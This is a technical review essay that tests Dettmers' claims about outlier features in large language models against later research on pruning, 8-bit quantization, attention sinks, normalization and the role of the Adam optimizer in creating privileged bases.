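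Dettmers knew that following his advice not to generalize from models below 6.7 billion parameters to larger ones would take a lot of computing. At Facebook he usually ran two or three 1.3-billion-parameter models at a time, on 128 graphics processors each, and research still felt slow. He proposes that researchers instead train models of, say, 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, measure the outliers in each along with whatever they want to study, such as a new architecture, and extrapolate both. He suggests that properties that need more than 175 billion parameters might already be measurable in the OPT models.

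The paper's own data show how difficult this would be. The share of affected layers in the three smallest Fairseq models was 25%, 64% and 52%, and someone with only those figures could hardly have predicted 100% for the next larger model. Forecasts of this kind can work for other properties. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studies attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. These heads appear abruptly during training, and a formula that uses only the batch size and the context length (how much text the model sees at once) predicts when, for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Model size made no significant difference. However, the formula predicts when the heads appear during training, while Dettmers wanted to know what larger models would do.

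### How many weights a large model can lose

The claim about feed-forward layers is the easiest to test. Pruning a model means setting some of its weights to zero. Dettmers writes that about 95% of the weights in computer vision models and 30% in language transformers can be pruned without severe damage, but "well below 5%" once the outliers have spread to every layer. He thinks the outliers cancel noise, which lets each set of neurons learn more features, so fewer weights can be removed. The post does not describe the experiment that produced these figures.

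Five months later, Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, removed half of the weights from every linear layer of the OPT models, feed-forward layers included, without any retraining. Their program takes one weight matrix W at a time, with inputs X from 128 sample texts, and looks for a matrix Ŵ with many zeros that changes the layer's output as little as possible:

minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖².

Removing a single weight w_m adds an error of w_m² / [H⁻¹]_mm, where H = XXᵀ describes how large the inputs are and how they vary together. The program removes the weights whose removal adds the least error and adjusts the others to compensate. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for this method and for magnitude pruning, the older method of deleting the smallest weights.

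| OPT model | Original | Half removed, SparseGPT | Half removed, by magnitude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17.46 | 17,000 |
| 2.7B | 12.47 | 13.48 | 265 |
| 6.7B | 10.86 | 11.55 | 969 |
| 13B | 10.13 | 11.17 | 12,000 |
| 66B | 9.34 | 9.32 | 4,200 |
| 175B | 8.35 | 8.21 | 43,000 |

This contradicts the post. On this test, removing half the weights hurts performance less at 6.7 billion parameters than at 1.3 or 2.7 billion, and not at all at 66 and 175 billion. Frantar and Alistarh suspect that larger models have more parameters than they need.

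If Dettmers used magnitude pruning, as was common, he had some reason to think that large models were dense. With that method, larger OPT models generally fail faster than smaller ones, and OPT-175B can lose only about 10% of its weights before it fails. But 10% is still more than "well below 5%", and BLOOM-176B can lose about 30%.

The outliers themselves help to explain why magnitude pruning fails. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, took the idea for their method, Wanda, from the 2022 paper. A small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies an outlier, so Wanda scores each weight by its own size times the size of its input:

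S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖₂,

where ‖X_j‖₂ is the root of the summed squares of input dimension j over the sample texts. For each output, Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores and leaves the rest alone. Take the row [2, −1, 60] and the weights [3, 4, 0.1] from the earlier example. Magnitude pruning would delete the 0.1 and change the result by 6. Wanda's scores are 6, 4 and 6, so it deletes the 4, the largest weight of the three, and changes the result by only 4.

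With half its weights removed, LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 under Wanda and 17.29 under magnitude pruning, compared with 5.68 for the intact model. When the team still ranked weights by magnitude but compared only weights that multiply the same input dimension, perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86. This is fairly direct evidence that outliers contribute to the higher perplexity, because an outlier can't distort a comparison between weights that share an input.

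Removing half of a model's weights does some harm with either method. Under Wanda, LLaMA-65B kept nearly all of its accuracy on seven tests (66.67%, against 66.97% before pruning), but its perplexity rose from 3.56 to 4.57, proportionally as much as LLaMA-7B's. With 70% of the weights removed, LLaMA-7B's perplexity reached 84.5, and updating the remaining weights lowered it only to 29.65.

Yang, Zhen and colleagues later improved Wanda by adding gradients from each block of the network to its score. Their *Wanda++* lowers perplexity by up to 32% compared with Wanda. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into separate patterns, to check which patterns survive pruning. At 50% sparsity, Wanda preserved 71.1% of the patterns in a Llama model but only 30.6% in a Gemma 3 model, and perplexity had already worsened substantially. How much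 one can prune varies between models, but these results don't support a collapse to under 5% at 6.7 billion parameters.

### Large models without the jump

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023), Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested whether size alone causes the outliers. If it does, models of the same size and design should have them to the same degree. They trained one 6-billion-parameter design from scratch many times with different training settings, then converted each resulting model to 8 bits with vector-wise scales and no 16-bit path.

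They varied weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training; gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update; dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network; and the 16-bit format. The table shows how conversion changed the average score on eight tests.

| Varied | Better setting | Worse setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight decay (no clipping) | 0.1: −0.09% | 0.001: −1.36% |
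| Gradient clipping (weight decay 0.001) | on: +0.41% | off: −1.36% |
| Dropout | none: +0.32% | 0.8: −0.57% |
| Number format (weight decay 0.01) | BF16: +0.77% | FP16: −1.73% |

Rounding shouldn't improve a model, so the positive figures suggest that differences of half a point or so are partly noise. The gaps for weight decay and number format are larger. The number-format gap fits the puzzling fact that BLOOM-176B, trained in BF16, converts to 8 bits much more easily than OPT-175B, trained in FP16. But even the worst variant lost less than 2%, so these runs didn't recreate the collapse of the large OPT models. They also stopped early, at 75,000 steps, and used models just below the supposed threshold.

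The full-length runs give stronger evidence that size alone does not make 8-bit conversion fail. The team used the best settings to train models of 13 and 52 billion parameters, and both converted almost without loss. For the 52-billion model, the paper variously reports a loss of 0.24%, a loss of 0.26% and a gain of 0.08 points, all negligible. On three of the tests, that model lost 0.01%, while OPT-66B lost about 42%.

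Ahmadian and colleagues also applied the 2022 detection rule and found no outlier dimensions in any of their 6-billion-parameter variants or fully trained models. They then lowered the cut-off from 6 to 4.2, the value at which their 410-million-parameter model had exactly one. Most variants still had none, but the FP16 model with low weight decay, which had lost 1.73%, had six. Other versions of the rule gave no clear pattern, even after Dettmers helped with the replication. The rule therefore works poorly as a general measure of how hard a model is to quantize. Later researchers have largely accepted the main finding. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the obstacle that outliers pose to low precision as "not a fixed cost of scale", and also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that avoided the usual outliers by using a different optimizer.

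In a self-published post, a writer called arb8020 repeated the 2022 experiment more directly by applying the rule to newer models. Five Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had outliers in 30% to 35% of layers and at 66% to 79% of positions, with no jump at any size. Seven mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks, had outliers in 29% to 63% of layers, with no visible pattern.

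This is weaker evidence than it looks. As arb8020 points out, the sweep covers only one family of ordinary models, and two of the mixture-of-experts models had weights in a 4-bit format. The counts are also odd, at 9,212 outliers for Qwen3-0.6B and 16,563 for Qwen3-1.7B. A model of the second size typically has about 2,000 hidden dimensions, so the script must have counted many of them more than once. Even if it counted each one separately for all 16 sample texts, that would leave about 1,000 per text, or half the model's dimensions. The percentages are averages over all these outliers, and the rule excludes anything below 25% of layers, so an average near 30% means most of them barely qualified. A few dimensions shared by every layer, as in 2022, would barely change such an average.

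The broadest recent survey, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026), ran 5,000 texts through 27 versions of open models and recorded only the single largest value in each. Among models with roughly 27 to 35 billion parameters, this maximum ranged from 132 in a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3.5 to 696,320 in Gemma 3, so parameter count alone does not predict how large a model's extreme values are. Within a family, larger models usually have higher peaks. In Qwen2.5 the maximum rises from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 13,248 at 7 billion and 30,848 at 32 billion, with no special jump around 6.7 billion. Chen and colleagues state that this is not a test for outlier features. A peak can come from one token in one layer, as a massive activation does, and it does not show whether large values occur in the same dimension across layers.

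## What the outliers do, and why they sit in single dimensions

What the outliers do for a model is a separate question from why each one sits in a single dimension instead of spreading over many. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), researchers at the AI company Anthropic, drew this distinction in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, which followed up Dettmers' findings. The questions are separate because a large value could be useful in any direction of the hidden state, and a training method could align large values with single dimensions without any benefit to the model.

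### The theory of two streams

To explain what the outliers do, Dettmers proposes that transformers have two streams of processing. One learns features that explain the input, and the other learns features that remove other features. To tell cats from dogs, for example, it helps to sharpen the eyes and ears, which differ, and to remove the fur colour, which often doesn't. Text has many weak, noisy features, and the more of them a model removes in its early layers, the fewer conflicts remain in the later ones. In the extreme case, a model would set 99 features out of 100 to zero and amplify the remaining one. Dettmers thinks this feature would be a discrete unit that later layers could store and reuse.

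In this theory, layers use the outliers for removal. If one dimension always holds a large value of the same sign, a layer can cancel any of its outputs by giving that dimension a weight of the right sign. Dettmers' example has four tokens, one per row, and an outlier in the third of four dimensions. After the multiplication, he applies softmax, which attention uses to turn scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

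| Hidden state | Weights | Product | After softmax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, −60, 4 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −65, 55, 55, −65 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3, 0, −50, −2 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −51, 49, 49, −51 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| −1, 0, −55, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | −55, 55, 55, −55 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 3, 2, −60, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −66, 54, 54, −66 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

The first number in the product is 0 − 1 − 60 − 4 = −65. The second differs only in the sign of the weight on the outlier, and is 0 − 1 + 60 − 4 = 55. Softmax then reduces the first and last outputs to nearly zero.

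This shows that the mechanism is possible, but not that trained models use it. The example also does less than the theory describes. It removes two of the layer's outputs, but the input features in the first and last columns still affect the remaining outputs. It also removes the same two outputs for every token, because the outlier hardly changes from row to row. A bias term, a constant that a layer adds to its output, could do the same, and GPT-2 already has bias terms. To remove features according to context, as the theory requires, the outlier would have to vary with the context.

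Dettmers' one supporting observation is that the outliers run through all parts of the network except the attention function and the second half of the feed-forward network. Both have non-linear functions that can easily reduce a number to zero, so he infers that the model uses up the outliers there.

### Heads with nothing to add, and frequent words

An attention layer has several heads, and each distributes 100% of its attention among the tokens. A head with nothing useful to add must still put that attention somewhere. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) found in *Quantizable Transformers* that such heads in BERT-base put nearly all of it on commas, full stops and separator marks. The model has learned to keep the contributions of these tokens small, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

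This workaround needs large numbers because softmax never gives exactly zero. For 100 other tokens to share only 1% of the attention, the favoured token's score must exceed each of theirs by about 9.2, and for 0.01% by about 13.8. A normalization step before attention shrinks large values, so the preceding feed-forward network has to produce even larger ones. Training keeps increasing these values because the other tokens always receive a little attention. In the two late layers the team examined, over 97% of the outliers occurred at separators and punctuation.

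Bondarenko and colleagues then gave each head a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that can switch off its output. In an OPT model with 125 million parameters, the largest value fell from 340 to 8.7. Perplexity after 8-bit conversion improved from 21.18 to 16.02, close to the unconverted model's 15.55. A second remedy, which lets softmax output exact zeros, worked well in BERT but made 8-bit OPT worse, and the team could not explain why. They did not test large models.

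The account fits massive activations better than outlier features, which are large at most tokens. *From Attention to Activation* separates the two by adding 1 to the denominator of softmax, so that a head can attend to nothing. In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, this cut a measure of outliers from 515 to 175 at the first token, but left it at about 140 for all other tokens.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found between 4 and 38 dimensions with extreme values for most inputs in the last layer of each of eight models. They had each model predict the next word for 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Setting the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B to zero cut its accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only those 36 dimensions, the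 model predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages.

The outliers constantly push the model towards common words. Even when Pythia-12B correctly predicted "States", they pushed it towards "the", and the other 5,084 dimensions had to outweigh them. This is a sensible default because common words occur so often. But Macocco and colleagues saw the pattern in only five of the eight models. OPT-13B, a larger member of the family in which ordinary 8-bit conversion failed, lost only 0.2 points of accuracy without its outliers. Also, most of the dimensions involved are not outliers in earlier layers, so the finding is weak evidence about the ones Dettmers traced through the whole network.

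### How one large value shrinks the rest

An account from January 2026 comes closest to the post. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, mostly members of the team behind the Qwen models, studied dimensions that are large for nearly all tokens. They argue that the large values act through normalization. Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a token's numbers by their root mean square and multiplies each dimension i by a learned weight λ_i:

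y_i = λ_i · x_i / √((1/d) Σ x_j²).

If 100 dimensions all hold 1 and all weights equal 1, the root mean square is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. If one dimension holds 60 instead, the root mean square rises to about 6.1 and the other 99 numbers shrink to 0.16. The outlier itself comes out at 9.9, which would dominate the others, but the learned weight can prevent that. In one Qwen model, the weight for the outlier dimension went as low as 0.004, compared with about 1 for most others. The outlier would then come out at 0.04, so it would shrink the other numbers while adding very little to the output itself.

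To test whether models need this, the team trained versions of a two-billion-parameter model, each on 120 billion tokens. The loss in the table is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Change to the model | Largest value | Final loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Values clipped at 100 | – | training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
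| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalization | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping caps every value in the hidden state, so it affects massive activations as well as outlier features. Once the attention heads had gates, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. Most of the damage from clipping therefore seems to come from its effect on attention, with a smaller part coming from the outlier features. In the last row, the team also placed a small learned gate after each normalization step. This let the model scale values down directly, and its largest value fell to 430. The loss fell from 1.964 to 1.951, which lowers perplexity by about 1.3%. The gain is modest, but it shows that a model doesn't need outliers nearly as large.

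These results support the post's general idea that the large values suppress other features, but not the selective removal that Dettmers describes, because normalization shrinks all the other dimensions by the same factor. A gate with a single factor for the whole row reduced the outliers about as much as a gate with a separate factor for each dimension, but only the per-dimension gate improved the model noticeably. Uniform scaling is apparently enough to replace the outliers, while selective suppression adds a benefit that the outliers did not provide. Qiu and colleagues leave open why a model needs the scaling at all.

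Jonathan Kummerfeld asked in the comments whether one could build the benefit into the architecture. Dettmers thought so, and mentioned a collaboration in which a modified transformer trained faster, though the group had not yet looked at its outliers.

### Why theory predicts no special dimensions

None of these accounts explains why the large values sit in single dimensions. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream should have no special meaning. Rotation methods for quantization rotate the stream and undo the rotation in the weights, without changing what any layer computes. A model therefore has countless equivalent versions, and in almost all of them a large feature would be spread over many dimensions. When single coordinates do have special properties, researchers say the model has a privileged basis.

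Elhage and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which indicates how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the d numbers in one token's row, with mean μ, it is

kurtosis = (1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)⁴ / [(1/d) Σ (x_i − μ)²]².

The coordinates of a random direction follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A row with one outlier and zeros elsewhere has a kurtosis of nearly d, the number of dimensions. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore reveals a privileged basis, without requiring a cut-off for outlier magnitude such as 6.

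Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those dimensions reached values above 6. The kurtosis of the hidden states was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the hidden states at random. They then checked the possible causes one at a time.

The first suspected cause was LayerNorm, a normalization step that subtracts the mean and learns a separate weight for each dimension. When it was replaced with a version that treats all directions alike, the model performed equally well, and its activations had, if anything, heavier tails.

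Rotating the finished model barely changed its loss, which is evidence against another possible explanation, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding numbers of very different sizes loses digits, and keeping them in separate coordinates might avoid this. The researchers also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. The stream's kurtosis dropped to 3, but the heavy tails reappeared inside the layers. When each read from and write to the stream had its own rotation, the tails almost vanished everywhere.

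Both rotated models predicted text as well as the original, so a transformer does not need its large values to sit in single coordinates. The experiments also suggest that the alignment builds up when all layers compute in the same coordinates, which fits Dettmers' observation that layers come to share outlier dimensions. The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the usual optimizer for language models. Elhage and colleagues attributed the alignment to Adam only provisionally, because they had ruled out other causes without testing Adam itself.

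### Adam and the architecture

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest optimizer, moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, the direction in which the error changes fastest. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of the gradient's square, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. Its steps therefore depend on the choice of axes, while SGD's do not. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 0.1). Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, say 1. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (7.14, 7.0), and Adam again moves 1 along each axis. In the original axes, this is a step of 1.41 for the first weight and 0 for the second.

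Direct tests support the suspicion. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why hardly anyone trains language models with it.

*From Attention to Activation* introduced OrthoAdam, an optimizer that keeps Adam's speed without favouring the model's own coordinates. It rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table shows GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. All but the last used the altered softmax that lets heads attend to nothing. The SGD runs lasted eight times as long as the others.

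| Optimizer | Normalization weights | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam | one for all dimensions | 140 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | one for all dimensions | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD | one for all dimensions | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one for all dimensions | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one per dimension | 381 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax | one for all dimensions | 323 | 27.3 |

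In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, combining OrthoAdam with the altered softmax lowered the kurtosis for tokens after the first from 352 to 3.0 without worsening perplexity. The last two rows of the table show that changing the optimizer was not enough when the normalization step had a weight for each dimension, as it does in most models, or when the model used the usual softmax. In a small Llama-style model, OrthoAdam alone left the kurtosis for tokens after the first at 170, but adding the altered softmax lowered it to 6.9. Adam is clearly one cause of the alignment, but coordinates can become special in other ways too.

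Changing the architecture can also prevent large outliers, even with Adam. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) removed the normalization layers, scaled down what each layer adds to the stream, and limited attention scores by other means. They used AdamW, the common variant of Adam, to train a standard model and a modified one, each with seven billion parameters, just above Dettmers' threshold. The standard model's kurtosis exceeded 600, while the modified model's peaked below 10 at the same loss. They averaged over tokens first, which gives a scale that starts at 1, so these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's. The runs were short, at six billion tokens, but the contrast was similar at 1.2 billion parameters over 90 billion tokens.

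In the small OPT design, He and colleagues also reduced the outliers by changing the optimizer while keeping the normalization. Replacing AdamW with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates that it learns during training, cut the kurtosis from 61 to 5. They conclude that the extreme outliers in large models come from an interaction between normalization layers and optimizers like Adam. This interaction explains the mixed results better than either one alone.

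The Qwen runs support the same conclusion, since they used Adam and ordinary normalization, and the models with gates still had much smaller peaks. But they are stronger evidence about the size of the outliers than about their alignment with single dimensions, because Qiu and colleagues report the largest values and not kurtosis, and a model can have a privileged basis without any values in the thousands.

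### Artifact or function

Researchers still disagree about whether the extreme values are a by-product of how people build and train transformers or something the models need. Two 2026 papers bear on this question, but both are about massive activations, so their results may not apply to outlier features.

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, June 2026) tested one version of the by-product view. The model uses the residual stream both to hold intermediate results and to read out its answer, and the extreme values might be a workaround that keeps something stable in it. Vemula split the stream into a scratch channel that layers can erase and a protected channel that they can only add to, and had the model read its answer from the protected channel. If the extreme values were such a workaround, the protected channel should have stayed free of them.

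In a model with 290 million parameters, the protected channel developed an outlier that was smaller relative to the other dimensions than in a standard transformer (7 times the median instead of 28) but more concentrated on the first token. A penalty on writing to the channel concentrated the outlier there even more. Vemula takes this as evidence that the model uses the feature for something.

A simpler possible explanation is that the model copied the outlier from the scratch channel to the protected channel. The protected channel receives its content from the scratch channel through a map that starts out as a plain copy, and the outlier appeared in dimension 22 of both. The experiment also did not vary the optimizer, and Vemula trained each configuration only once.

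*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, from October, suggests that both sides may be partly right. Three copies of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their three largest dimensions at the token that attracts the most attention. In each copy, which dimensions were largest was settled early in training and then didn't change. When the researchers suppressed the largest dimension in a small model and resumed training, it grew back.

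The optimizer settings determine how large the values get. Weight decay counters the growth that AdamW sustains, and the peak value scales roughly as one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halves the peak. The large values may also be useful because they weaken the gradients that accumulate at a token to which many others attend. This effect depends on the overall size of the token's row. Several dimensions contribute to that size, and removing the largest one changed it by only about 5%. The model may therefore need a large row at that token, with chance early in training determining which dimensions make it large.
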